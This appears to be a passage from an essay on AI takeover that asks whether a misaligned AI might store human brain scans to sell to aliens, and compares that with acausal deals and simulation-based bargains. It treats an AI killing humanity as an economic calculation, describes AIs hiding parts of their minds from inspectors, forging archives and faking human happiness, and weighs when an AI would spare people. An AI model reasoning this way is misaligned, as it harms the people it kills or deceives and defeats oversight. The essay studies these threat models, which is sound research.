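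Asking the people wouldn't settle the matter either. *Karma tests in logical counterfactual simulations* describes simulators who edit their creatures' minds so that they never notice anything false in their world, even false mathematics. People from such a simulation would sincerely say that they came from Earth. Some rescuers might decide that these people had lived and deserved rescue too, but then sellers would have a reason to create more of them.

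Earth itself would be better evidence than its inhabitants' word. A buyer could compare fossils with genomes in the archive, match skeletons to individual scans and check people's memories of a city against its ruins. Greenblatt, however, expects industrial expansion to destroy Earth's surface by default, and perhaps to take the planet apart. Keeping the whole planet would use about 10⁻²⁶ of the usable matter in the endowment. The Sun has about 333,000 times Earth's mass, so a 1 percent chance of receiving one star system for the archive would justify giving up the matter in more than 3,000 Earths. But working around an intact planet could slow the AI's expansion, and that chance would justify a delay of only a tiny fraction of a second.

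The seller could instead keep a small collection of preserved brains. Eight thousand would weigh about 11 tonnes. The buyer could scan them itself and compare the results with the seller's files, which would test the files' accuracy directly and reveal most later changes to them. A preserved brain would also be harder to forge than a file, since the forger would have to build it.

Some of the best clues would be gone by the time of the sale. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s roughly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, and forensic scientists can estimate when a person was born from the amount in their tooth enamel. But half of this carbon decays every 5,730 years. After 100,000 years, five or six parts in a million remain, and a sale might be hundreds of millions of years away.

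Evidence about the planet is also weak against the most likely forger, an AI that really did come from Earth, killed everyone without scanning them, and later found out that their minds were valuable. It would have the same fossils and ruins as an honest seller, and if it had kept the internet, it could invent people who fit every surviving photograph and tax return.

The AI cannot alter or block light that left Earth before the takeover, as long as that light stays ahead of the AI's probes. According to the proposal to warn aliens, Earth's atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. A civilization with good telescopes may therefore have recorded a living planet at Earth's location long before the AI offered to sell it human minds.

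Seeing this from far away takes very large telescopes. Earth reflects about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight. At a distance of a billion light years, a telescope would need a mirror nearly 100,000 kilometres across, more than seven times as wide as Earth, to catch one particle of that light per second. Long observation might then detect oxygen, but it wouldn't identify anybody. The buyer must also have been watching at the right time. Light from the last century before takeover passes any given telescope in a hundred years, and no message can overtake it to tell a more distant observatory to look. Even a perfect recording would show only that Earth had life, so it wouldn't expose a forger that really came from Earth.

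**Commitments published before contact.** A seller can make its archive much harder to alter undetected by publishing a fingerprint of it early. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. Any change to the file changes the string, and finding another file that gives the same string is believed to be practically impossible. The seller would broadcast the fingerprint soon after takeover. If its probes travelled at three quarters of the speed of light, a buyer 370 million light years away would receive the fingerprint about 120 million years before the first probe. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, so the seller could publish it without disclosing that the archive held the minds of eight billion dead people.

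The AI could also build the fingerprint so that the buyer could check one scan at a time. It would compute one string for each person, combine the strings in pairs, and repeat until only one was left, which takes 33 rounds for eight billion people. To show that a particular scan was in the original archive, it would need to send the buyer only that scan and 33 strings totaling about a kilobyte.

The buyer would then know that the archive hadn't changed since the broadcast, but not whether it was genuine to begin with. The date still makes forgery harder, because a forger would have to simulate its eight billion people before publishing, while its industry is small and using two thirds of humanity's yearly energy is a real burden. Honest sellers that need a month to scan people have a similar burden, so an early broadcast distinguishes them from forgers only if scanning people takes fewer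 resources than inventing them in the same detail. A seller could also publish several fingerprints and later reveal whichever suited the customer. Civilizations could catch this by comparing their recordings, although doing so might take a billion years.

**Samples.** After the seller has published a fingerprint, the buyer can choose people at random and ask to see their scans. If 1 percent of the archive is fake and the inspector can recognize a fake, a sample of 300 people has about a 5 percent chance of including no fakes, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. The buyer has to choose the sample, because a seller with 8,000 genuine scans and eight billion fakes could otherwise show only genuine ones. Sampling reduces how much the buyer has to examine and how much the seller gives away, but it can't detect a fake that would also pass a full inspection.

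None of these checks could show that no other copies exist. Copying a file leaves no mark on the original, and a scan that has never been run contains no memory of what happened to copies that were run. A rescuer worried about repeat sales or mistreatment would have to learn about the seller's conduct from the seller itself.

### Looking inside the seller

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might be able to inspect another AI's mind to check whether it will steal from it. If that is too hard, AIs could redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or two AIs could jointly oversee the building of a third that both trust to represent their interests. These suggestions appear in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

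Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind AIs on Earth that agree among themselves and leave humans out. Two civilizations that meet in space would have no common hardware or history, so checking each other would be harder. They would also have a much stronger reason to try, because the border between them divides millions of galaxies, while the archive might be worth a small fraction of one. If they find a safe way to inspect each other, they will probably use it to avoid a war, and the buyer could then ask about the archive with little extra effort. An honest seller should prepare for this by keeping a complete record of what it did from the takeover onwards. If other sellers can open their records, buyers will think the worst of one that refuses.

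An inspection of this kind could answer every question in the table, but it could also fail in several ways. A seller that had forged the archive might have deleted its memory of doing so, or built a negotiator that sincerely believed the archive was genuine. Soares has described an AI that hides a small extra part in its own mind, then cooperates with inspectors capable enough to notice it and cheats those that miss it. The buyer would need to read minds well enough to know that it hadn't missed anything, and it would also have to check that the mind it was shown was the one in charge.

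Opening its mind to a stranger is also dangerous for the AI, because it could reveal the AI's abilities, aims and weaknesses to a civilization that may be more advanced and better at deception. If it is generally hard to make AIs that share their makers' aims, the stranger is probably a misaligned AI too, and its own display of honesty might be a trick.

The inspector faces danger too. *distant SIs* warns people building an AI not to let it think about alien superintelligences, because it might model a hostile one in enough detail for the model to break out and take control. An inspector running a stranger's actual code would have much less room for error than an AI that only imagines distant aliens.

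The two sides could reveal less by jointly building a third AI to examine them both. It would answer only the questions they had agreed on and then erase itself, so neither would learn the other's weaknesses. But each side would have to be able to spot any trap the other had hidden in the design. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could spot one set by a superintelligence, and an alien civilization far behind the seller might do no better. The method works best between near equals, and it is hard for either side to know in advance whether they are evenly matched.

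An AI could try to show that it is trustworthy without letting others inspect its mind. It might keep its makers alive and well to show other civilizations that it can restrain itself and tolerate weaker beings. But it could make humans "smile for the cameras" whatever their lives were like. If faking human happiness takes fewer resources than providing it, a cynical AI would fake it, and observers who expected this would ignore smiling humans. Perhaps the best reply is that an AI that treated people well would want outsiders to be able to tell, so it might invite observers and keep durable records. That would help only if the observers could travel freely and talk to people the AI hadn't chosen. The problem is worse with stored minds, because the AI could edit a person's opinion of it in ways the person couldn't detect.

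### Paying the seller

The seller has to check the payment too. If the buyer pays by promising to make paperclips in its own territory, the seller has to explain exactly what a paperclip is and watch the buyer for as long as the promise lasts. In the 2022 argument over logical decision theory, Soares pointed out that even something as simple as "diamond" is hard to specify to a mind that thinks in entirely different terms. A real misaligned AI is unlikely to want anything as simple as paperclips, and it may be the only one able to recognize what it wants.

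Payment in matter and energy at the border avoids most of this. The seller can weigh a planet or measure a star's output, and then use the material however it likes. The buyer could also pay with territory by pulling its probes back from some star systems, but the territory is worth only what the seller can hold, since the buyer could take it back after receiving the minds. Useful knowledge would be easy for the buyer to deliver, but the seller would face Arrow's problem, because it couldn't judge the knowledge's value before receiving it.

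The buyer and seller could split the sale into instalments. Suppose the seller delivers the archive in 1,000 parts of eight million people each, and the buyer pays for each part before receiving it. A cheating seller could steal only a thousandth of the price before the buyer stops. The seller also gains nothing directly by withholding a part, because sending a copy takes almost no resources. If the two sides were a light year apart, each exchange would take about two years and the whole sale about two thousand, which is short compared with the wait for contact. The seller might still hold back the last part to demand more, and the buyer would have to treat this like any other ransom demand. Instalments work less well with collectors, who might stop buying after the first eight million people.

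Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related argument about humans and AIs. They say that without trade, each side's best strategy is to disable the other first, but that if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, the two sides could trade repeatedly in small amounts and would both have future gains to lose. Human and AI businesses could trade indefinitely, whereas an archive runs out after the last person. Salib and Goldstein's proposal also depends on courts. Trading in instalments replaces some of what a court does, but it can't make either side honour the last instalment.

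Encryption would let the seller deliver the archive before being paid. The seller would send the whole archive encrypted, along with the fingerprints, and decrypt whichever scans the buyer chose to test. The buyer could not use the rest until the seller sent the key, which could be as short as 32 bytes. The two sides would then only have to exchange the key for some matter, and they could have a third party hold the key.

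This third party would hold the key in escrow and release it once it saw the payment arrive. The payment is matter, so the holder could check it with a telescope and wouldn't have to understand human minds. A neighbouring civilization could hold the key, though it might be a billion light years away and might prefer to sell it. The jointly built AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be a better holder if the two sides could build it. *Trustworthy Computing* proposes a shared computing environment in which AIs could trust each other enough to band together against any that broke an agreement, until cheating was no longer worthwhile. That works among many AIs within reach of one another, but when two civilizations meet at a new border, there may be nobody else to join in.

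### Taking instead of buying

A stronger party might take what it wants. If the seller's probe carries a readable copy of the archive, the buyer can capture the probe. The seller can prevent this by sending only an encrypted copy and keeping the key far inside its own territory. Encryption wouldn't stop an invasion, but a buyer strong enough to conquer the seller would have a much better reason to do so than the minds, since the seller may hold millions of galaxies and the archive might sell for 0.0015 of one. The buyer would then get the archive along with the territory. A stronger seller can likewise take the buyer's matter and keep the minds. A sale therefore needs two sides that can't easily conquer each other.

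Assadi doubts that strength matters this much. *The case for AI property rights* argues that violent seizure is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears being next if seizure becomes normal. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says this fear could protect humans even if AIs had no use for human labour. People could live on income from their property, and AIs would leave it alone because taking it might damage capital markets as a whole. If the same held between civilizations, a buyer would pay for the archive to keep its other neighbours' trust.

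Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people don't call a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen, and that AIs could just as consistently respect one another's property and ignore that of humans. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and expect its human residents to end up in control, even if nobody can predict how. On this view, the fear of being the next to lose one's property protects only those whom the powerful regard as similar to themselves.

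A seller with millions of galaxies is probably not defenceless against its neighbours. Distance also weakens Assadi's argument. Civilizations that have just met have no shared capital market to damage, and news of a theft might take a billion years to reach the next one. A civilization that has stopped growing stronger and can already defend its borders also has less reason to fear being robbed next. So a reputation for paying is worth something to the buyer, but much less than in a single economy on Earth.

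Rescuers also have reason to hesitate before paying, because most of them would regard the people in the archive as captives who don't belong to the seller. They might think it better to free the captives by force than to buy them. But AIs that expected rescuers to use force would have no more reason to scan people than AIs that expected a single asteroid in payment.

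## How this trade differs from acausal deals

A buyer and a seller who trade stored minds at a border can inspect, pay and rob each other because each can physically reach the other. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who never interact. Each agent acts on a prediction of what the other does, and is rewarded by what the other independently does somewhere it can't reach.

Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and they live in universes that can never affect each other. Each cares about the total amount of its product across both universes. The metal in each universe happens to suit the other AI's product, so each AI can make either 1,000 of what it wants or 3,000 of what the other wants. If both make what they want, there will be 1,000 paperclips and 1,000 staples, but if they swap, there will be 3,000 of each. Neither can send a message or check the result, but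 if each understands how the other thinks, both may decide to swap.

The paperclipper gives up 1,000 certain paperclips for a better chance of 3,000. It should do so only if the probability that the other AI makes paperclips is higher by more than 1/3 when the paperclipper makes staples. Its choice can't cause the other AI's choice, but the two choices can still be correlated if both AIs reason in the same way, or if each can work out what the other will decide. Soares imagines a partner that is a rock with the word "cooperate" on it. The rock cooperates whatever anyone does, so an AI that wants paperclips accepts the gift and gives nothing back.

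Trade in stored human minds differs from acausal deals in almost every practical respect, but people who hope that trade will save humanity often mention the two together. Turchin's pact of good behaviour, a "great universal deal" that he describes as acausal, would include humans, aliens, the owners of any simulation we live in, and the AI's own future versions.

| | Selling scans at a border | Acausal deal over people on Earth |
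|---|---|---|
| Do the parties meet? | Yes, in person or by signal | Never |
| What must the AI predict? | That someone will turn up and want the scans | Who exists elsewhere, what they want, and whether they would pay only if it complies |
| What must the payer predict? | Little, because it can examine the goods | That this AI exists, what it values, and whether it would comply |
| What is the payment? | Matter, energy or territory | Things the AI values, in a place it will never see |
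| When does the deal take effect? | At contact, perhaps hundreds of millions of years after takeover | As soon as the AI can predict the payer, possibly before it kills anyone |
| What can go wrong? | No neighbours, forgery, theft | A wrong guess about who is out there, or a payer whose conduct doesn't depend on the AI's |

### What an AI that counts only physical effects would do

An agent following causal decision theory considers only the physical effects of its act. An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. An agent following logical decision theory chooses for every copy and prediction of itself at once.

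Newcomb's problem is the standard case on which decision theories disagree. A predictor offers you two boxes, one containing $1,000 and one closed. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. A causal agent takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what is already in them. Evidential and logical agents take only the closed box, provided the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Soares describes a variant in which someone has already decided whether to fill the closed box without predicting anything, and in that case the logical agent takes both boxes too.

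In the staples example, the causal AI makes paperclips because making staples would not cause any paperclips to be made anywhere. It would still sell brain scans, because that trade works through physical steps. The AI scans brains, probes carry the files to a border, and a buyer who wants them hands over matter. The AI can therefore give up some metal for a good enough chance of getting more back. Evidential and logical agents reach the same answer by the same calculation.

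Selling stored minds to aliens doesn't require the AI to reason acausally, which is an advantage because nobody knows how an AI that takes over will reason. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that it will be something like a causal agent, and he considers causal reasoning very common among humans. A commenter disputed the claim about humans, arguing that people don't respond to threats as causal agents would.

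Decision theory still affects how the sale ends. A seller that follows causal decision theory gains nothing by sending the last batch of scans once it has received the last payment. Derek Parfit described a similar problem, in which a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the man would pay him on reaching town. A man who followed causal decision theory would keep his money once he was safe, so a driver who can predict this leaves him in the desert. Soares says he would pay, because when he pictures himself refusing at the cash machine in town, he pictures himself dying in the desert. If a buyer and seller both reasoned this way, and could read each other's minds well enough to know it, they wouldn't need instalments or escrow.

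Learning more about the world also affects the two deals differently. Better telescopes help a seller of scans, since it can stop spending on an archive that nobody will buy. But an evidential agent can influence, in the evidential sense, only what it doesn't yet know. If the paperclipper calculates that the other AI is making staples, its own choice is no longer evidence about what the other AI makes, and the deal fails. Logical agents avoid some of this trouble by following the policy they would have wanted before they learned the answer. Some people who work on this therefore worry that an AI or a government might learn too much too early, or make rash commitments because it thinks others are racing to commit first. A seller of scans has much less reason to rush, because its customers won't arrive for a very long time.

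### Why Soares points to the border

In his 2022 argument, Soares said that anyone who hopes for rescue through trade should discuss the sale of stored minds to "aliens on the borders of space", because bargaining with distant universes adds a step to the argument without giving more reason for hope. He doesn't deny that distant beings might care about humanity.

Any rescuer must be kind and prefer saving humans to anything else it could buy. A distant rescuer must also work out that a particular paperclipper exists and predict its decisions well enough to make paperclips only if it complies. The AI will never see those paperclips, so it must be able to predict confidently that they will be made. If most aliens are unkind, both the border sale and the distant bargain fail, but this is easier to notice in the border sale because there is no decision theory to distract from it.

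Price also favours trade at the border over acausal deals. Soares argues that paperclips are cheapest to make in a universe where a paperclipper is already at work, and that a flourishing civilization is cheapest to pay for where an AI already shares its makers' aims. A distant coalition that wants more happy people would therefore do better to create them at home. This argument is persuasive for buyers who don't mind who is happy, but they wouldn't pay for scans at the border either. A rescuer who wants these particular people to live can't get them more cheaply elsewhere.

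Soares also asks why hopeful people don't rely on aliens who simulate Earth and recover human minds from the simulation. Aliens who could predict an AI and its victims well enough to bargain over the victims might be able to simulate them without paying the AI. A reader replied that this would satisfy only aliens who think a recovered mind is as good as physical survival. Aliens who want the original people to go on living would still have to bargain with the AI, and would have to reach it before it killed anyone.

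Critics also replied that much of the 2022 argument was about why an AI wouldn't give humans half the universe, when keeping them alive might take between a millionth and a trillionth of it. Soares answered that even one star system could be turned into a great many paperclips. The AI would leave it to humans only if there was some real chance that their decision to build it had depended on whether it would repay them. He thought a superintelligence could push that chance below 10⁻²⁴, which takes about 80 fair coin tosses' worth of evidence. Scans of its makers' brains would help it check, so an AI could use the scans to show that it owes humanity nothing and then keep them to sell.

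His argument against humans bargaining on their own behalf seems sound, but "no further hope" overstates the case against bargains that distant aliens make. An AI can sell stored minds at a border only if it has alien neighbours, and it may have none. Acausal deals with distant aliens don't depend on cosmic expansion or travel speed. In a large enough universe, somebody kind almost certainly exists, as Greenblatt argues.

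Acausal deals can involve civilizations across a larger universe, but a larger universe also contains more species that have lost control to AI. The help each species can expect depends on how many civilizations lose control for each one that survives and can offer something in return, and that ratio doesn't improve as the number of civilizations grows. Acausal deals mainly protect a species against the chance that it has no neighbours, and they offer less protection because it is difficult to identify each AI and its preferences.

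### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi gives the most concrete version of a distant rescue. In it, humans who have kept control of their own AI and settled much of the universe simulate worlds less lucky than theirs. To earn ten planets, a simulated AI that takes over must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, change its own code so that it never harms humans, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real before changing its code, the humans running the simulation stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

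Suppose an AI that takes over Earth thinks there is a chance s that it is in one of these simulations. If it is in the real world, sparing people loses it one planet, and if it is in a simulation, sparing them gains it ten. It should spare them if

10 × s > 1 − s,

which means that s must be more than one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If the AI thinks there is only an even chance that future humans will keep the promise, s must be more than one in six.

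The AI needs only causal reasoning to respond to Matolcsi's scheme, because if it is in a simulation, its good conduct would physically lead to the reward. But the humans who provide the reward need acausal reasoning, because they give planets to simulated AIs and can't affect the Earth whose people they hope to save. Matolcsi says that, as far as he can tell, his scheme is the same as acausal trade. He uses simulations partly to reach AIs that wouldn't bargain with a world they can't affect.

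An AI that multiplies each prize by its probability would respond equally to a million simulations that offer ten planets each and to one that offers ten million planets. He prefers the million simulations, because an AI might, like many people, ignore a prize it thinks it is very unlikely to win.

In an acausal deal, whatever humans give the AI has to come from a world that humans won. Soares considered a deal in which humans ask the AI for half the universe and promise to give 1 percent of the universe to copies of it that they run later. The AI would end up with 51 percent of the universe if it agreed and all of it if it refused. In Matolcsi's version, humans avoid this problem by offering planets that the AI could never have taken.

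In an acausal deal, the number of planets humans must promise depends on how often they win. If they win in one world out of 1,000, they must promise more than 999 planets for each planet spared, for instance by running 100 simulations and giving the AI ten planets for each. Covering a delay takes a much larger reward, since a year's pause loses an AI far more than one planet. Matolcsi would raise the reward to do this. He thinks people would contribute one ten-millionth of humanity's resources, which is ten times his upper estimate of what a year's delay would lose the AI. That is enough only if humans win in at least one world in eleven.

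Soares doubts that humanity, starting from where we are now, survives in anywhere near a fifth of the branches of quantum mechanics. Being unsure whether humanity will survive doesn't imply that it survives in that many branches, because unknown facts, such as how hard it is to control an AI, may already have settled the outcome in nearly all of them. If survival now would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the survivors have about 3 × 10⁻²³ of the total weight. Even if they offered everything they owned, the offer would be worth about 26 stars to the AI at Soares's figure for a star, and fewer than three on Ord's highest count.

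Greenblatt replied with an argument about Soares's own work. Suppose that the risk of takeover would be one in ten billion higher without Soares, and that a single quantum accident could decide whether someone as useful is born. That accident could then change the odds of takeover by about one in ten billion, vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that very few accidents might have been enough 50 years ago. His figure was for people who can already tell that self-replicating factories are close, although his best guess was that even now it would take more than 75 accidents.

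These estimates differ widely. If survivors have a billionth of the weight, buying a year's delay at Ord's rate would take a fifth of everything they own. Matolcsi concedes that trade becomes difficult at about that point. Buying only stored minds, at Greenblatt's trillionth, would take a thousandth. So if humans rarely win, the survivors might be able to buy people's stored minds but not save their lives.

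Branches that split off long ago contain more survivors, but those survivors are less closely related to us and have more lost populations to look after. Soares also expects rival bids. An AI that wants staples and has conquered its own world might offer two planets of paperclips for one of staples, and humans would have to beat that offer.

He raised another difficulty, which is that survivors have to guess what the AI wants. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and survivors would have trouble working out which one killed their relatives. Suppose real AIs come in 1,000 equally common kinds, and the survivors, unable to tell which, simulate a million kinds. Each real kind then gets a thousandth of the simulations it would have got if the survivors had known which kinds were real, so the survivors need a thousand times the resources for the same effect. This is about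 ten bits of ignorance, and each further bit doubles the resources needed.

Matolcsi answered with an example of two AIs, one simulated and one real, with different goals and different histories. If neither can tell which one it is, both give up a planet, so the real one spares its people even though nobody has simulated it in particular. This works while the AI can't judge whether it is the kind of AI that the real world tends to produce. A more capable AI might be able to, so he asks the AI to change its code before it becomes much smarter. Soares thinks that even a young AI would notice.

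Another reply in the comments was that an AI that conquered the universe could run its own simulations of young AIs and reward them for ignoring humans. The commenter compared this to Alice and Bob fighting over a pie. If Bob would win with probability p, he can expect to negotiate a share of roughly p, and running simulations afterwards won't get him more. Matolcsi accepts that the share depends on p, but he thinks it can be large enough to save Earth, and that an AI that values every planet equally wouldn't outbid people who would give several planets to save one Earth.

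Greenblatt prefers to think of a mutual insurance scheme among civilizations that don't yet know whether they will lose control of their AIs. In Soares's example, each member that survives gives a millionth of its resources to the AIs of members that didn't. If one in a thousand survives, and distance and other frictions reduce the amount by another factor of a thousand, a trillionth of a universe goes toward each lost species. That matches Greenblatt's guess of the resources needed to keep people only as uploads, so it might be enough for scanning people but probably not for leaving them alive.

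Soares objected that nobody wants to share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that the smoker should have joined at age ten. Soares then compared the offer to a contract that is void if you read the fine print, because each member must decide without using what it knows about its own competence. He also worried that similar civilizations fail for similar reasons, so nearly all the members might need rescuing together. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one in a thousand civilizations that look about as competent as ours would keep control.

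Soares expects a sale to local aliens to do more for people's prospects than acausal deals. If distant buyers did win the bidding, he guesses they would be a coalition of kind aliens, with surviving humans as a small part of it at most. His view depends heavily on how correlated failures are, which nobody can measure well from a single planet.

### Predictions, policies and reputation

The trade is causal because the aliens hand over matter only if they receive the scans. The AI still has to predict their demand, since it has no buyer within reach when it scans people. A farmer who plants wheat in spring similarly predicts that people will want bread in autumn, and may never have met the miller, but nobody pays for the wheat if it burns. In the staples example, by contrast, a fire in the paperclipper's warehouse would make no difference to what the other AI made, because that AI acts on a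 prediction and never receives a delivery.

Aliens might adopt a policy of paying for the minds of lost species long before they meet a seller. For the seller, this is still an ordinary sale to a customer whose behavior it predicted correctly. The aliens' reasons may be partly acausal, though. By the time they meet the AI, it has either made the scans or not, and payment can't change that. A buyer that counts only physical effects will therefore pay only what it takes to get this archive, perhaps one asteroid, plus something for its reputation among sellers it may meet later.

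A price of one asteroid would not cover the seller's cost of making the scans. With a 1 percent chance of a sale, the AI would need a price between 300,000 and 30 million stars to break even, even if it waited to scan humans until its industry was a million times larger. A buyer that follows logical decision theory might pay that much, because it is choosing a policy for all such meetings, and a distant AI would predict that choice when deciding whether to scan. So a purely causal AI might make scans only because it expects buyers who follow a different decision theory from its own.

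An AI might also treat its makers well for the sake of its reputation. It can't know who will learn what it did, and killing everyone can't be undone. A civilization it meets later might take it for a ruthless maximizer and refuse to share territory or form a coalition with it. This reason applies even if no aliens exist, as long as the AI thinks they might. In a 2026 argument for preserving an AI's makers on these grounds, the conclusion is different for each decision theory. The table lists those conclusions beside the two trades.

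| Decision theory | Would the AI sell scans? | Would it keep its makers alive for its reputation? | Would it make an acausal deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes, if the expected payment is larger than the cost | Only while it expects them to be useful, for instance in avoiding retaliation | No, unless it thinks it may be in a simulation |
| Evidential | Yes, on the same terms | Perhaps, since sparing them could be a sign that it will survive contact, but so could ruthlessness | Yes, if its choice is evidence about the payer's and it doesn't already know what the payer will do |
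| Logical | Yes, on the same terms | It has the strongest reason, if AIs that reason like it treat their makers in the same way | Yes, if the payer's conduct depends on its decision procedure |

Ordinary reputation is causal, because an observer learns how the AI behaved and treats it accordingly. In the acausal version, an AI's choice to spare its makers also determines how similar AIs elsewhere treat theirs. The verdict that logical decision theory favors sparing them seems too generous. A paperclipper doesn't care how other AIs treat their makers. It gains only if the same decision procedure also makes stronger AIs spare weaker ones, and if it expects to be the weaker party in some later meeting. Even then, it could follow one policy towards other AIs, which can predict it, and another towards humans, who mostly can't and so would get nothing for cooperating, like Soares's rock.

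A related idea is Nick Bostrom's "cosmic host", a group of powerful civilizations whose norms a new AI might have reason to respect. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that this idea assumes, without enough support, that alien and artificial minds will come to think alike. In the paper's early tests, families of current language models had different leanings, and all of them stayed centred on humans even when a written constitution pushed them towards a wider view. Models trained on human writing are weak evidence about aliens, but the differences between them are a reason not to assume that all advanced minds agree.

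Keeping humans alive may also take too few resources to impress anyone, just as a small donation is little evidence of a billionaire's generosity. An AI could treat them far more generously, but it would then give up more. Others may also not care how humans are treated. Countries have quarrelled over whaling and the treatment of exported cattle without much effect on the rest of their relations, and humans might matter about as little in a settlement between two civilizations. An AI that expected this would have no use for living humans, though it might still find a buyer for the scans.

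The archive does little for the AI's reputation. An observer who wants to know whether the AI restrains itself around weaker beings would learn from eight billion scans that it killed everyone and kept copies of their minds. An AI that wanted both a good reputation and minds to sell could leave a few thousand people alive and scan the rest, which would be a poor outcome for almost everyone.

### What an early bargain can ask for

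Timing is the difference that matters most to the people involved. A buyer who arrives hundreds of millions of years after takeover can receive only what the AI kept. The buyer could pay more for living people than for scans, and an AI that predicted this might have kept some people alive. But keeping people alive until contact would take far more work than storing scans. The wait could be thousands of times longer than humans have existed, and if it outlasted Earth's habitable period, the AI would have to move the people or shade the planet.

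An acausal bargain can include leaving people alive, because the AI can act on its prediction as soon as it makes one. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts both causal and acausal compensation as reasons why an AI might keep humans alive, and acausal compensation works only if the AI can take account of it before killing everyone. Matolcsi's request for a billion years of freedom on Earth depends on the same assumption. Acausal deals can therefore protect living people in a way that border sales can't easily match, which weakens Soares's claim that such deals add no hope.

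An acausal deal to spare humans has to work when the AI is least able to make it. Predicting minds in other universes takes a mature superintelligence, but the AI has to decide whether to kill people around the time of takeover, when it may still be fighting. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that the AI could leave people alive until it could run powerful simulations, check whether anyone in another universe would offer something in return for sparing them, and kill them if nobody would. This way it wouldn't have to give up a share of sunlight forever, although it would still have to work around living people during its early growth.

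Under Matolcsi's terms, the AI can't wait, because it has to bind itself before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. A suspicious AI might react as Soares did to the insurance contract. Matolcsi does allow the AI as much time as it needs to change its own code safely. He expects a careful AI to want this anyway, since it would have to solve the same problem before building smarter successors.

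An AI that is unsure could also preserve brains instead of keeping people alive. It could still scan the brains later for a buyer at the border, but it couldn't collect a reward for never having killed anyone. If the AI thinks distant trading partners care mainly about living people, it has to spare people early or lose that reward for good, whereas it could trade scans for as long as the brains last.

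A distant trading partner could still have some influence after everyone on Earth was dead. It could reward the AI for running the scans in decent conditions, as Matolcsi would with two planets, or for keeping them away from cruel buyers. An AI that had killed everyone without preserving any brains would have nothing left to offer a distant partner or a buyer at the border.

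## Stored, running or alive, and whether it counts as survival

An AI that wants human minds available for future buyers could keep people physically alive, run emulations of them, or leave their scans in storage. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt and a commenter both thought an AI would have some reason to preserve humanity in case somebody wanted it, but they disagreed about how it would do so. The commenter expected forced uploading or stasis, while Greenblatt thought many people might stay alive in the ordinary sense.

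### The case for storage

The commenter compared the AI's position to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. A standard objection is that there might be many gods who want different things, and an AI preparing for unknown buyers has the same problem. Some buyers might pay more for a living humanity with its own star system. Others might care about humans but prefer a pristine copy to a population that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions. Others might only be curious, and a stored copy would suit them.

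The commenter argued that scans keep the AI's options open while it doesn't know who would bid most. It could sell them to the widest range of buyers, and rebuild the solar system later for anyone who wants to see people living in it. It would lose only buyers who insist on a solar system that was never interrupted, which the commenter thought a strangely specific thing to care about. Curious buyers who want to keep humans as if in a zoo could also bid against altruists and push up the price.

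This is a good argument for making scans, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to kill anyone. The AI could scan people and also leave them alive, if it can scan a living brain without destroying it. If it can't, it could let people live out their lives and preserve each brain at death. It can always turn a living person into a scan later, but it can't turn a scan back into a life that nobody interrupted. Keeping people alive therefore leaves more options open than storage does, and the AI's choice comes down to cost. Let E be the extra payment that buyers would give for people whom the AI never killed or stored by force, q the chance of receiving it, and d the extra cost of leaving people alive. The AI should leave them alive if

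q × E > d.

With the earlier figures for delay, if d were a month's delay and q were 1 percent, E would have to be about 33 galaxies. Few buyers at a border would give that much.

### The case for keeping people alive

Greenblatt replied that d is much smaller. An AI has to round people up either way, whether to scan everyone before they die or to keep everyone alive in shelters. He thought the two delays were comparable, and that keeping people physically alive would take between one and a thousand times the resources of uploading them.

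The commenter found even a thousandfold difference implausibly small, since one option means supporting people for generations and the other means storing files. Greenblatt answered that the upkeep hardly matters once the AI is rich. The AI could expand at full speed until it had the industry to build shelters, then move people in, pausing its expansion where necessary so that environmental damage didn't kill them. After that, it could finish expanding. The commenter accepted that the initial delay was the main question.

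Greenblatt's comparison seems right for an AI that wants all eight billion people. An AI content with a sample could shelter or store 8,000 people with very little delay, but nearly everyone would die either way. If the buyer arrived hundreds of millions of years later, an AI that had used shelters would be offering the distant descendants of the people it sheltered, unless it had extended human lives enormously. To satisfy a buyer who wanted the people alive today, it would also need scans or preserved brains of them.

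Greenblatt also expected much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from someone who wanted to respect their wishes. If people regard forced uploading as death, such a buyer would pay the AI not to do it, and the extra cost would be small. He thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for humans as killing them.

The commenter thought aliens could care about so many things that their wishes were unlikely to match those of people now living. Many high bidders might want to help humans but still put them in a pleasant zoo that also served some other purpose. The commenter suspected that aliens would respect human agency about as much as humans respect the agency of trees, and less than they respect that of dogs. A gardener who is fond of a tree may still move it or take cuttings without wondering whether it would agree.

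Greenblatt asked another reader to imagine that humans had kept control of their future and met aliens who didn't want to be replaced with computing hardware. The question was whether humans would do something to the aliens that the aliens considered as bad as death. The reader answered with the example of a planet of conscious paperclippers whose established morality requires them to build a superintelligent paperclip maximizer and let it turn everyone, including their children, into paperclips. The reader predicted that a significant faction of humans would demand violent intervention, even if the paperclippers strongly objected. The example is extreme, but kind people do overrule wishes they find horrifying, and aliens might find some human wishes horrifying.

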